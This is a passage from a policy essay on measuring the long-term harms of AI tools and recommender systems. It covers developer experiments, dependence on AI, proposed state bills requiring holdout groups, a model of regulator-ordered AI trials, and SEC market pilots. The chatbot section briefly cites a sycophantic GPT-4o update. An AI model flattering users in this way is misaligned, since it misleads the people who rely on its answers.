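The same refusals can hide harm, if people rely on AI most heavily in the work that they withhold. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, each of which takes four hours without AI. They submit 60 to an experiment and withhold the 40 that they would hand over almost entirely to AI:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Serious flaws per 100 tasks without AI | Serious flaws per 100 tasks with AI |
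|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 submitted | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 withheld | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 10 |
| All 100 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2 | 5.2 |

In the experiment, AI would appear to save 5% of developers' time and cause no additional flaws. Across all their work, it actually saves 33% of their time and makes serious flaws 2.6 times as common. Recruiting a thousand more developers who withheld the same kinds of task would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

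A researcher who knows that people are withholding the most promising tasks can infer that the measured benefit is probably too small. The researcher can't make a similar inference about harm, because the withheld tasks might contain more flaws, as in this example, or fewer, if AI is most reliable where people most want to use it.

### Dependence on AI

People may gradually become less able to work without AI. This harm is among the hardest to measure by taking AI away, because the people who depend on it most have the strongest reason to refuse to give it up. Suppose that after a year of using AI, 30 of 100 developers take 50% longer to complete tasks without it than they did before, while the other 70 are unaffected. The average increase is 15%, but if all 30 refuse to take part, the experiment will find no increase.

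However, refusing to work without AI doesn't prove dependence, because a person can dislike working without it and still be able to. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Dependence can also look like a benefit. METR measured the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

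Suppose a task initially takes ten hours with or without AI. If better AI cuts the time with AI to eight hours, *S* is −20%. If the AI does not improve but developers lose practice and need 12.5 hours without it, *S* is also −20%. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to know how long similar tasks took before these developers began using AI, or compare them with developers who had never used it.

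Technical failures can show whether workers have come to depend on an AI tool, and workers can't opt out of them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined periods when the customer-support assistant stopped working. Agents who had used it still performed better than before they had it, and the improvement was greater for those with more exposure. The carry-over was beneficial, apparently because agents had learned from the suggestions. This is evidence against dependence in that job over a few months, but it may not apply to programmers who hand over whole tasks to AI for years. A company could run the same test by switching off a tool for a few hours on randomly chosen days.

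### METR's alternative designs

METR proposes six ways of studying AI's effect on developers. Three do not require anyone to give up AI: analysing records of developers' work, asking better survey questions and testing AI agents on their own. Records are plentiful, but heavy and light users of AI differ in other ways, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Tests of agents measure what the software can do but not how it changes the person who uses it.

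Surveys are easy to run, but people may misjudge AI's effect. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Developers in the first trial had been wrong about their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates of how much value AI added to their work than any other group in the survey.

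The other three proposals keep the random assignment:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.** These would probably reduce refusals, but a short experiment gives slow harm no time to develop.
- **Fixed tasks chosen by the researchers.** Developers could no longer withhold the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, although they could still decline to join. The tasks would also be less realistic than work on the developers' own projects.
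- **Random assignment of developers instead of tasks.** Each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. If it lasted long enough, this design would be the best of the six for detecting dependence, because the comparison group would not be using AI on their other tasks.

METR acknowledges that the last design would make recruiting developers harder and reduce statistical power. Suppose 57 developers completed 800 tasks, and task times for the same developer had a correlation of 0.2. By J-PAL's formula for groups, the 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

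Paying people enough to give up AI could be expensive. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's pay to keep AI for that month. For someone earning $150,000 a year, that is about $3,600. Paying 100 such people that amount monthly for a year would cost more than $4 million, and half of those invited might still refuse. METR treats the 29% as weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and employers receive much of the value of the work. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month, much as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did with Facebook.

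### Randomizing before adoption spreads

Making people wait for a tool they have never had is easier than taking away one they use every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from 2024, when many scientists were still working without AI. The researchers randomly assigned recent preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) to receive either AI-written feedback or nothing. They emailed feedback on 15,542 papers to the scientists who wrote them and compared these papers with 15,478 that were assigned no feedback.

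Over the next month, authors who were sent feedback posted 12.55% more revised versions. The absolute difference was small, about five additional revisions per 1,000 papers. No group received an email without feedback, so a reminder about the paper might have had some of the same effect.

The researchers also examined what the authors wrote over the following year. Among those who had shown little sign of using AI before, software estimated that AI had produced 15.0% of the text in later abstracts by the group sent feedback and 14.2% in the control group. A single email had slightly increased later use of AI. But every author in this analysis had started at 10% or less, so the control group had apparently begun using AI as well. (Some of this rise may be measurement error, because the researchers had selected authors with low initial scores.)

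Wang and colleagues call the early period of adoption a "rare window for effective randomization". After that, even a comparison group that follows the rules may be exposed to AI. In METR's first trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which have AI built in. The experimenters whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites and letting people admit to breaking the rules without penalty. These measures are practical for a few days in a laboratory but much harder to maintain for a year at work.

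Randomizing early also has a drawback, because the first users are inexperienced and the first version of the tool may be poor. An experiment that ends after a few weeks measures only that stage. To detect harm that develops slowly, an employer would have to choose a comparison group before the first wave and withhold the tool from some of those workers after the last planned wave, while the tool improves and their colleagues learn to use it.

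## Bills that would require holdout groups

Facebook and Twitter kept holdout groups voluntarily, and the public learned the results only when the company allowed publication or someone leaked them. In 2026, legislators in Minnesota and Illinois introduced bills that would require online platforms to keep such groups and would make the results public. The Minnesota bills never left committee, and the Illinois bill was still in committee in May.

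### From an expert report to state bills

The proposal came from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a centre at Georgetown University that connects research with technology policy. The institute convened 16 experts, including Leif Sigerson, who was later lead author on *Evaluating for the Long Term*, and Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's recommendations.

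American legislators introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and many other attempts at regulation aimed to restrict algorithms or personalised feeds. Moehring and colleagues argue that chronological feeds also have faults, such as rewarding accounts that behave like spammers. They would rather push platforms towards "long-term user value", meaning what people want from a service on reflection rather than what they click on in the moment.

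Holdout groups would let the public check whether platforms were doing this. A company that depends on advertising is under pressure to raise activity every quarter, so its teams may drop a change that lowers activity at first but leaves people more satisfied a year later. Moehring and colleagues expect that a company would favour changes that look good after a year if it had to publish a yearly comparison of people who did and did not receive its changes. It could still keep the individual changes secret, because the comparison would cover all of them together.

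In November 2025 the Institute turned these recommendations into a draft law, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill*. Bills in three states drew on its work the following year:

| Bill | Sponsors | Introduced | Would require a holdout group | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama HB 171 | One Republican | 13 January 2026 | No | Died in a House committee |
| Illinois SB 3454 | Two Republicans | 5 February 2026 | Yes | In a Senate committee in May, with no recorded votes |
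| Minnesota HF 3980 | Five Democrats | 5 March 2026 | Yes | Never left its first House committee |
| Minnesota SF 4380 | Three Democrats | 11 March 2026 | Yes | Never left its first Senate committee |

The Alabama bill would have made platforms disclose what their ranking systems take into account, and let users block or request types of content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed these provisions in *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) but urged legislators to add long holdout experiments. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists the bill as dead.

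The Illinois bill gained its second sponsor in late April and an extension until 15 May, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026). In Minnesota, track.mn's *HF3980* lists only one action on the House bill, its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. A new Minnesota legislature meets in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce the legislation.

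Illinois and Minnesota did pass other laws about children and social media in 2026. Sue Rezin, who had introduced the holdout bill, was one of the sponsors of the Illinois law. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) explains that the law uses an age that parents set on a child's device to adjust features such as algorithmic feeds. Minnesota banned infinite scrolling and personalised feeds on the accounts of children aged 15 or younger. Legislators in both states were apparently more willing to restrict features for children than to require long experiments on everyone.

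### What the bills would require

The Minnesota bills follow the model text almost word for word. A platform would have to keep at least one holdout group for 12 months or more and assess every design change to its recommender system this way. Each year it would publish the metrics it uses for long-term user value, with results for the holdout group and for "the rest of the user base". It would also pay for a yearly independent audit. A state official would write the detailed rules and could exempt some protective changes.

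The model bill is much less specific than the report behind it:

| | Recommendation in *Better Feeds* | Text of the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 12 months, with a new group every year | At least 12 months |
| Members | Representative in age, region and activity, with extra people from groups at risk | Left to the state's rules |
| Size | Big enough to detect a change of about one percentage point if yearly changes are typically a few points | Left to the state's rules |
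| Outcomes | Retention, user surveys, and measures of harm and benefit | The platform's own metrics for long-term user value |
| Audit | Covers both versions of the system and the make-up of the group | Must be comprehensive and accurate, but the platform need not publish it |

Legislation normally leaves details to an official, which lets a state correct mistakes without passing a new law. But it also means the bills alone don't show whether the published comparisons would be useful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) would have taken effect in January 2027 but given the attorney general until January 2028 to write the rules for holdout groups. A platform could have spent the first year running a group that the rules then made invalid.

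### Would the comparison be sound?

#### Choosing the group

The bills define a holdout group as users exempt from design changes and do not mention random selection. A platform could fill the group with volunteers or with people who rarely log in. Even the representative group that Moehring and colleagues describe, matched to other users on age, region and activity, need not be chosen at random. The state's rules could require random selection. Without it, differences between the holdout group and other users could not be attributed to the design changes.

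#### One state's residents

Under each bill, a "user" is someone located in that state. Suppose a platform has 4 million users in Minnesota and holds out 1% of them, or 40,000 people. If a harm ordinarily affects 1 person in 1,000 over the year, the holdout group will have about 40 cases, enough to reliably detect a rise of 44% or more. A 1% holdout from 200 million users nationwide would have 2,000 cases, enough to reliably detect a rise of 6% or more.

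Surveys would have a similar problem. If 5% of the 40,000 held-out people answered a yes-or-no question on which opinion was evenly divided, the minimum detectable effect would be about three percentage points. Detecting a one-point effect would take around 20,000 answers from the holdout group. At the same response rate, that would mean holding out about 400,000 people, a tenth of the platform's users in the state.

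A platform could avoid this by keeping one national holdout group and reporting results for the whole group as well as for the Minnesotans in it. The bills would allow this but not require it.

Small companies would have too few users to detect small effects. The bills cover any platform that does business in the state and uses personal data to rank or recommend items, regardless of how many users it has. An online shop with 5,000 Minnesotan customers and personalised suggestions would apparently need a holdout group and a yearly audit. Even if it held out half of its customers and all 5,000 answered a survey, the minimum detectable effect would be about four percentage points.

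#### The rest of the user base

"The rest of the user base" is a poor comparison group because its membership changes. Suppose a platform draws its holdout group in January from existing users, 80% of whom are satisfied. By December, people who joined during the year make up a fifth of the users outside the holdout group, and only 60% of them are satisfied. The platform would report 80% satisfaction in the holdout group and 76% in the rest, so its changes would appear to have done harm even if they had no effect. If new users were more satisfied than existing ones, the same comparison would hide harm.

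Twitter avoided the problem by keeping a second random group for comparison and adding new accounts to both. The state could require the same.

It would also need to say how to count people who leave. If a platform puts extra teenagers into the holdout group, as Moehring and colleagues suggest, it must give each of them less weight when calculating the average for the whole group. The bills mention neither adjustment.

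#### An old system that decays

Moehring and colleagues want the platform to freeze the holdout group's experience when the experiment begins. But unless the platform keeps retraining the old version on new posts and products, that version's recommendations will get worse, and every later version will look like an improvement. Moehring and colleagues warn that a company could also use its control of the holdout group to exaggerate its progress, so they want auditors to inspect both versions.

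The bills leave open whether retraining counts as a design change. If it does, the platform cannot retrain the old version, which will perform worse as its training data becomes outdated. If it does not, the platform may retrain the old version on data from users of the new one, which can contaminate the comparison in the way Brennan and colleagues found.

#### Hundreds of changes at once

A platform may change its recommendation algorithms dozens or hundreds of times a year, and a single holdout group cannot separate the effects of those changes. Suppose 99 changes each raise the share of satisfied users by 0.05 percentage points and one lowers it by three points. The published result would be a gain of about two points, which would hide the harmful change.

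Later changes would also be tested for less time, because the 12 months in the bills apply to the group, not to each change. If a platform starts a group in January, closes it in December and spreads its changes evenly over the year, the average change will have been in use for six months when the group closes, and the last ones for only days. To observe every change for a full year, the platform would have to keep each group for two years, with two groups running at any time.

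A yearly total would still be useful as a warning, although a good total would not show that each change was safe. If people who received all the changes were clearly worse off, the platform would know something was wrong and could use separate experiments to find the cause.

#### The change that the bills themselves require

The bills would also require every platform to set its recommender system, by default, to maximise one or more measures of long-term user value. For many platforms this would be the largest design change in years, and the one whose effects legislators would most want to know. The requirement makes no exception for a holdout group, so a platform that left held-out users on the old default would appear to break the rule, but switching them too would leave no comparison group. An explicit exception for held-out users would solve this.

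### Who decides what to measure

The bills define long-term user value metrics as those the platform itself uses. These metrics must reflect people's considered preferences, as expressed in surveys, settings, ratings, search queries and similar information. A company could meet this requirement with one question about whether people enjoy its service.

The definition seems to exclude retention, the first outcome on Moehring and colleagues' list, because continuing to open an app is behaviour rather than a stated preference. It also misses harm that people do not notice or do not blame on the platform. For example, someone who has come to believe a false medical claim may still be satisfied with her feed.

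Platforms would also report on the same measures they had set their systems to maximise. That invites the metric gaming that participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described. If a platform learns that people give higher ratings just after seeing posts from friends, it can show such posts before each survey. Ratings will then rise in the group with the new version whether or not anybody is better off.

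The state official could reduce these problems through disclosure rules, such as a minimum set of outcomes to report. But a company could reply that the law lets it choose its own metrics. Putting the required outcomes in the law itself, along with the size of each group and the minimum detectable effect, would be safer. The bills require none of these, so a platform could publish nearly identical averages from groups too small to detect serious harm.

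### Chatbots and the European Union

The bills probably do not cover a chatbot's ordinary answers. They define a recommender system as a process that determines the "selection, order, rank, relative prioritization, or relative prominence of items", and a chatbot writes a new answer instead of choosing an existing one. The bills could be read to cover these answers, because "items" include text, "any other method of automated selection" is a broad phrase, and the bills list prompts among the information that users provide. But a typed prompt can also be a request to a search engine or a video service, so the mention of prompts does not show that the bills cover chatbots.

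A chatbot that uses its memory of someone to rank products, news stories or advertisements would fit the definition much better, but the holdout duty would apply only to changes in the ranking, not to changes in the model that writes the answers. The duty would very likely not have covered OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Legislators who wanted to include such updates would need to cover systems that generate content, and to state whether a new model, a new memory feature and a new set of standing instructions each count as a design change.

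Nobody appears to have proposed a similar duty for chatbots, or for platforms in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. People choose that version themselves, so those who do are not a valid holdout group.

### Minnesota's law on publishing experiments

A Minnesota law, passed in 2024 and in effect since July 2025, requires social media platforms to publish results from experiments they choose to run. A platform must describe every "product experiment" on 1,000 or more users, including the conditions it compared. It must also report how each condition affected how much users viewed or engaged with three kinds of content: posts that users rate as high or low in quality, posts that match or conflict with users' stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules.

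The law applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*, and its definition of "user" covers only people in Minnesota. Minnesotans are about 1.7% of Americans, so a random national test of roughly 60,000 people would include about 1,000 of them, enough to meet the law's threshold for experiments. Many tests on the largest platforms would qualify. If a company today ran an experiment like Facebook's minimal integrity holdout, which removed controls on clickbait, the law could make the results public.

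But Minnesota's law does not require platforms to run experiments, or to run them for long. A company could avoid the publicity by leaving Minnesotans out of its tests or including fewer than 1,000 of them. Companies also do not have to report effects on sleep, mood or mental health. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* does not define "product experiment", so a company might argue that a holdout group it keeps for routine monitoring is not one.

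NetChoice, a trade association for social media companies, sued on 30 June 2025 to block the disclosure requirements. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* reports that the group compared a platform's ranking of posts to editorial decisions and argued that the state was forcing companies to speak. Minnesota's legislators kept the requirement when they amended the law in 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* also requires platforms, from July 2027, to explain how they estimate users' ages.

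### Should the law compel holdout groups?

The main argument for a legal requirement is that companies have little reason to publish results that make them look bad. Moehring and colleagues write that companies don't disclose most holdout experiments. Companies do sometimes publish awkward findings voluntarily, as Twitter did with its study of political parties. But a company that published bad results alone would look worse than competitors that published nothing, which is a reason to require all of them to publish.

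Minnesota's existing law does not require companies to run experiments. The proposed bills would require them to keep holdout groups but not to measure harm, and a law can more easily make a company keep a group than make it want to look for harm. A company could run the required comparison, measure satisfaction and avoid asking about anything worse. Listing the outcomes that companies must measure would fix much of this problem.

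#### Free speech

The most serious legal objection is based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. When Minnesota was considering its 2024 law, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected that the bill would interfere with platforms' editorial discretion. A holdout requirement arguably goes further than a disclosure requirement, because it would make a platform keep showing some people an arrangement of posts that it had decided to abandon, as if a newspaper had to keep printing last year's front-page layout for 1% of its subscribers.

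The duty to publish results could also be challenged as compelled speech. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about the health effects of using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). NetChoice (2026) cites that ruling in a suit against Minnesota's warning labels and argues that a state may not compel companies to deliver its preferred message.

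Supporters can reply that a table of a company's own measurements is not a message written by the state. They can also cite recent rulings on laws that regulate how platforms work. In October 2026 a federal appeals court allowed Florida to enforce limits on children's accounts. According to Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026), the court considered the law content-neutral, partly because the law defines platforms by their features. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is suitably tailored to that interest. A holdout duty is also content-neutral, since it applies to every design change regardless of which posts the change promotes.

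The Florida ruling offers only partial support. It was a preliminary decision about protecting children, whereas the holdout bills cover adults and would control how a platform ranks posts for some of them. No court has yet decided whether a state can require a holdout group. The bills state that they should not be interpreted to conflict with the First Amendment, but that sentence would not save a requirement that a court found unconstitutional.

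#### Cost and damages

Many large platforms already keep holdout groups, so the law would mainly require them to keep one for longer, maintain the old version properly and pay an auditor. For a small platform, the cost could be considerable and the results nearly useless. The law could avoid this by covering only platforms above a minimum size, as Minnesota's 2024 law already does.

The damages are harder to defend. The model bill and the Minnesota bills treat any violation as an injury to a user and set damages at $5,000 per user, or the actual loss if that is greater. If a court decided that one late report had injured all 4 million users in the earlier example, the platform would owe $20 billion. Reckless or knowing violations could add punitive damages of $7,000 each. Such sums would give a company a strong reason to comply, but they might also persuade it to switch off personalised recommendations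 in the state, which would end the experiment. The Illinois bill omits the fixed sums and relies on the state's existing consumer-fraud law.

#### Delayed improvements

Critics could also object that people in the holdout group wait at least a year for improvements. Only they would be delayed, because the bills let platforms give changes to everyone else immediately. The bills do not require platforms to tell users they are in the holdout group or let them leave it, although either would make the delay easier to justify.

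Withholding a protective change matters more, as it did for the people whom Facebook held out of its quality controls. The state official could exempt a change that reduces "direct and immediate harms" without increasing engagement or revenue. The engagement condition stops a company from labelling any profitable change as a safety measure, but whether a change meets it can depend on when engagement is measured. Controls like Facebook's, which seemed to reduce activity at first and later increased it, could qualify at launch and fail later.

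A protection against slow harm would not qualify if its benefits were not immediate. Suppose a platform stops recommending videos late at night because it thinks years of poor sleep will damage people's health. The holdout group would keep getting the late-night recommendations. Even if other research had already shown that the change protects people, the bills offer no clear way to extend it to that group.

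## Market trials ordered by a regulator

The state bills would have required comparisons only after a platform had released a change. A regulator could also act earlier, by letting a company release a new AI system to a limited number of people and using the results to decide whether to allow a full release. Economists have modelled when this would be worthwhile. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, has ordered similar trials of trading rules.

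### The economic case for a compulsory trial

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer with a finished algorithm whose harms are uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer can release it to everyone or to a small group. In the second, after any results have come in, the algorithm goes to everyone or comes off the market.

The algorithm can cause two kinds of harm. Internal harm affects the person using it, and in the basic model people take this harm into account when deciding whether to buy. External harm, such as political polarisation, affects every household, including those that don't use the algorithm, and grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer bears little or none of the external harm and is more optimistic about it than the rest of society.

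The recommended policy has two stages. If the expected benefit per user exceeds the expected harm, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the first release to a trial, and approves or bans the algorithm afterwards. A trial of *μ* people produces useful information with probability $(\mu/\kappa)^\alpha$, where *κ* is the smallest trial certain to do so and *α* is between 0 and 1. In a population of *N*, the best size is

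$$\mu = \kappa\left(\alpha\Lambda\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

or *κ*, if the formula gives a larger number. Λ is the expected gain per person from making the second decision with the trial's results, divided by the expected loss per person in the trial.

Suppose an algorithm is worth $10 to each of 100 million people, and its external harm is equally likely to be $4 or $30 per user. The average harm is $17, so immediate release would lose $7 per user on average. If a trial reveals the true figure, the regulator can release the algorithm in the good case, gaining $6 per user, and ban it in the bad one. The information is therefore worth $3 per person on average, and Λ is 3/7 if the two periods count equally. With *α* at 0.5, the best trials are:

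| Smallest trial certain to be informative (*κ*) | Best trial size | Chance that it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 1 million | 100% |
| 50 million | 9.2 million | 43% |
| 100 million (everyone) | 4.6 million | 21% |

In the first row, the trial's expected cost is $7 million and its expected benefit is $300 million. In the last row, the trial will probably reveal nothing, and the regulator will then have to ban an algorithm that has a 50% chance of being worth releasing.

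Guerreiro and colleagues also consider making developers pay for the harm they cause. This works if everyone agrees about the risks, but a developer that expects no harm also expects to pay nothing, so the policy won't deter it. The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but the right charge would depend on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer could lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works even if the regulator doesn't know those beliefs.

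The recommendation has changed with each version of the model. In the first, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and favoured combining testing with liability for harm. In a 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how innovative the algorithm would be. Trials and approval were only second best in that version, because a developer could still build something riskier than society would want. The 2026 version takes the algorithm as given, so its favourable result concerns which algorithms to release, not which ones companies should build.

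### Harms that a trial would miss

The model assumes a successful trial produces a public signal about harm, but it does not specify how to measure that harm. External harm reaches users and non-users equally (*c* is 1 in the earlier notation), so the regulator would need to run the trial in separate communities.

Some harms may also appear only at scale. In the model, external harm is proportional to the number of users. It might instead grow with the square of that number, for example because false stories spread faster when most people's friends use the same system. A trial on 1% of the population would then cause only one ten-thousandth of the harm of full release. A regulator who multiplied the trial's result by 100 would underestimate the harm of full release by a factor of 100.

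The model also assumes that harm in the first period equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a trial is as likely to overstate the harm as to understate it. But if an algorithm damages people's sleep or skills only after two years, a six-month trial will always understate the harm, no matter how many people take part. The model partly protects against this error because it counts any uncertainty left after a trial as part of the expected harm, so a regulator can refuse an algorithm even if the trial found little wrong with it.

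The second decision is also final in the model. In practice, a regulator could turn the trial into a holdout by approving an algorithm on condition that a random group stays without it for several more years. The regulator could then withdraw approval if harm appears.

If nobody can reverse a release, the regulator can only decide once whether to allow it. This is a concern for AI models that anyone can download. But a developer could first offer such a model through its own servers, where access can be withdrawn, and publish the files only after a trial.

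All households in the model are identical, so it doesn't matter who takes part in the trial. Real users differ, so a regulator measuring effects on the public would need to choose participants at random. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of limiting access to learn about risks.

### The short-selling pilot

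The SEC's best-known trial concerned short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. Since 1938, a rule called the tick test had restricted short selling in falling markets. A trader could sell short only above the last price, or at the last price if the most recent price change had been an increase. Nasdaq had used a similar rule, the bid test, since 1994. Supporters believed these rules stopped short sellers from driving prices down.

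The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007) describes how the agency tested that belief under a set of rules called Regulation SHO. The agency took the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large and small American companies, and sorted the stocks by exchange and then by trading volume. It suspended both tests for every third stock, starting with the second. The other two-thirds remained under the old rules as a comparison group.

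Anyone with the sorted list could work out which stocks the SEC would choose, so the selection was not truly random. But a company's exact place in such a list is unlikely to affect how its stock behaves, and the two groups were statistically similar beforehand. The pilot began on 2 May 2005, four months late because the industry needed time to prepare its computer systems. The SEC planned to run it for a year and later extended it to August 2007.

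SEC staff analysed the first six months and found that the restrictions had reduced short selling as a share of trading, so they constrained traders. But the staff found no effect on the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back, or on how much prices varied from day to day. Prices varied slightly more within the day in stocks without the restrictions. If short sellers had been pushing those stocks below their true value, sharp falls followed by recoveries should have become more common than sharp rises followed by falls. The staff found no such asymmetry.

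Nine of 12 outside experts at a roundtable explicitly supported removing the restrictions, and the other three gave no direct opinion (SEC speech, 2006). The SEC abolished the tests for all stocks on 6 July 2007.

The financial crisis followed, and some critics blamed the repeal for making it worse. By December 2008, the SEC was answering questions from Congress. Two of its economists studied how restrictive a new version of the rule would be (Aromi and Caglio, 2008, *Analysis of a short sale price test*). According to National Law Review's *Trading Halts and Other Trading Restrictions*, the SEC introduced an "alternative uptick rule" in early 2010. The rule restricts short selling in a stock only after its price has fallen by 10% in a day.

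The pilot could not show whether the old rule would have helped in the crisis. Its first six months were calm, and including more stocks would not have helped, because they all traded in the same calm market. The SEC then ended the comparison by lifting the rule for every stock. If it had kept a random third of stocks under the rule, it could have compared the groups as prices collapsed in 2008, although a temporary ban on shorting financial stocks would have complicated the analysis. An AI system could likewise do little harm in ordinary times and serious harm during an election or a recession. Researchers can use a holdout group to measure that harm only if the group is still in place when such an event happens.

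### Effects on the comparison stocks

Traders can move between stocks, so lifting a rule for one stock can affect another. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (*Potential Pilot Problems*, 2019) measured this spillover when the pilot began in 2005 and at the full repeal in 2007, using the 20 trading days before and after each change.

They looked at how aggressively short sellers traded on the New York Stock Exchange. A patient seller waits for a buyer and earns part of the gap between the buying and selling prices. An aggressive seller accepts the best offer immediately and gives up that gain. Lower average earnings therefore indicate more aggressive selling. These are the averages in hundredths of a percent of the share price:

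| Stocks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: restrictions lifted | 4.1 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| 2005: restrictions still in force | 4.3 | 5.9 | +1.6 |
| 2007: restrictions lifted | 5.9 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| 2007: already free of restrictions | 3.1 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

In 2005, a standard comparison of the two groups gives an effect of 3.5, but nearly half of it came from a change in the control stocks, which were meant to show what would have happened without the pilot. Boehmer and colleagues think aggressive short sellers moved from the restricted stocks to the unrestricted ones. In 2007, short selling became more aggressive in both groups, probably because some traders want to short a whole list of stocks at once, which became practical only when every stock on the list was unrestricted. The standard comparison therefore gives 2.7 instead of the full 3.8.

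Short selling in the two groups also became less synchronised after the partial change in 2005 and more synchronised after the full one in 2007, which supports both explanations. The evidence for spillovers is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the groups. The researchers could estimate spillovers only by comparing the same stocks before and after the change, so other events in those weeks could have contributed. Adjusting for market conditions reduced the 2007 spillover from 1.1 to 0.8, and one of two further checks did not confirm that this smaller figure was significant.

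The spillover changed direction between the partial release and the full one. The same could happen with AI. If a third of shops received an AI sales tool, they might take customers from the other shops, so a trial would overstate the tool's effect on total sales. If every shop had it, people might start to distrust sales messages in general. A regulator could look for both effects by varying the share of shops with the tool from town to town. The SEC could not do this because it had only one national stock market.

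### Hundreds of questions for one experiment

The list of pilot stocks, their prices and the companies' accounts were all public, so researchers could use the pilot to study almost anything about a company. By 2019, more than fifty other studies had used it, according to a correspondent quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019). *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of outcomes examined at over 400.

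If researchers test *S* independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and the pilot affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^S$$

| Outcomes tested | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 400 | Nearly 100% | 20 |

The problem is the same whether one researcher runs all the tests or 50 teams run a few each. Journals also tend to prefer positive findings, so readers may see the 20 false positives but few of the 380 correct null results.

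Heath and colleagues simulated the reuse of an experiment with real financial data, testing 293 outcomes of which ten were truly affected. Researchers would find the ten true effects and about 25 false ones, so roughly seven in ten of their discoveries would be wrong. At the 5% significance level, only about 14 false positives would be expected among the 283 unaffected outcomes. The simulation used state laws introduced at different dates, a setting in which the standard tests evidently produced too many false positives.

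The remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Heath and colleagues suggest raising the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors to at least 2.5 after five earlier findings from the same experiment and to 3.0 after 20. When they applied stricter thresholds to research on state laws about company takeovers, only 28 of 73 significant results remained significant. Many findings from the short-selling pilot also fell short of the stricter thresholds.

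A stricter threshold makes real harm harder to detect. Raising the threshold to 3.0 increases the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to 3.84 standard errors. The first section's holdout of a million people could then reliably detect a 12% rise in a harm but not a 9% rise, which would require almost twice as many people.

A regulator can limit this loss by listing the most important harms before the experiment begins. One method Heath and colleagues tested puts the intended effects first, so that they face the lowest threshold and later ideas face higher ones. A regulator can also have the test repeated on a new random group, where a false positive has only about a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction. Researchers cannot repeat the stock market trial under 2005 conditions, but an AI company could draw a new holdout group each year.

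### The Tick Size Pilot

The SEC's next large trial tested whether wider price steps would encourage trading in smaller companies. Most American stocks trade in steps of one cent. Boehmer and colleagues describe how the Tick Size Pilot put about 1,200 stocks into three test groups and left about 1,400 as a comparison. The first group had price quotes in steps of five cents. The second also had limits on trade prices, and the third added restrictions on trading away from the exchanges.

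Each group had the same requirements as the previous group plus one more, so researchers could estimate the effect of each addition. An AI company could use the same design to separate the effects of a new model from those of a new memory feature, by giving one group the model alone and another group both.

The pilot ran for two years from October 2016. The gap between buying and selling prices widened in the test groups, making small trades more expensive, and the SEC let the pilot expire without making the wider price steps permanent. The trial spared most investors this added cost, but those who traded the test stocks paid more for two years.

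### The Transaction Fee Pilot and the power to experiment

In December 2018 the SEC ordered a third trial, the Transaction Fee Pilot, on the fees that stock exchanges charge. Many exchanges charge one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other. Critics say this tempts brokers to send customers' orders to the exchange with the best rebate instead of the one with the best price. The pilot would have lowered the maximum fee for one group of stocks, banned rebates for another and left the rest unchanged.

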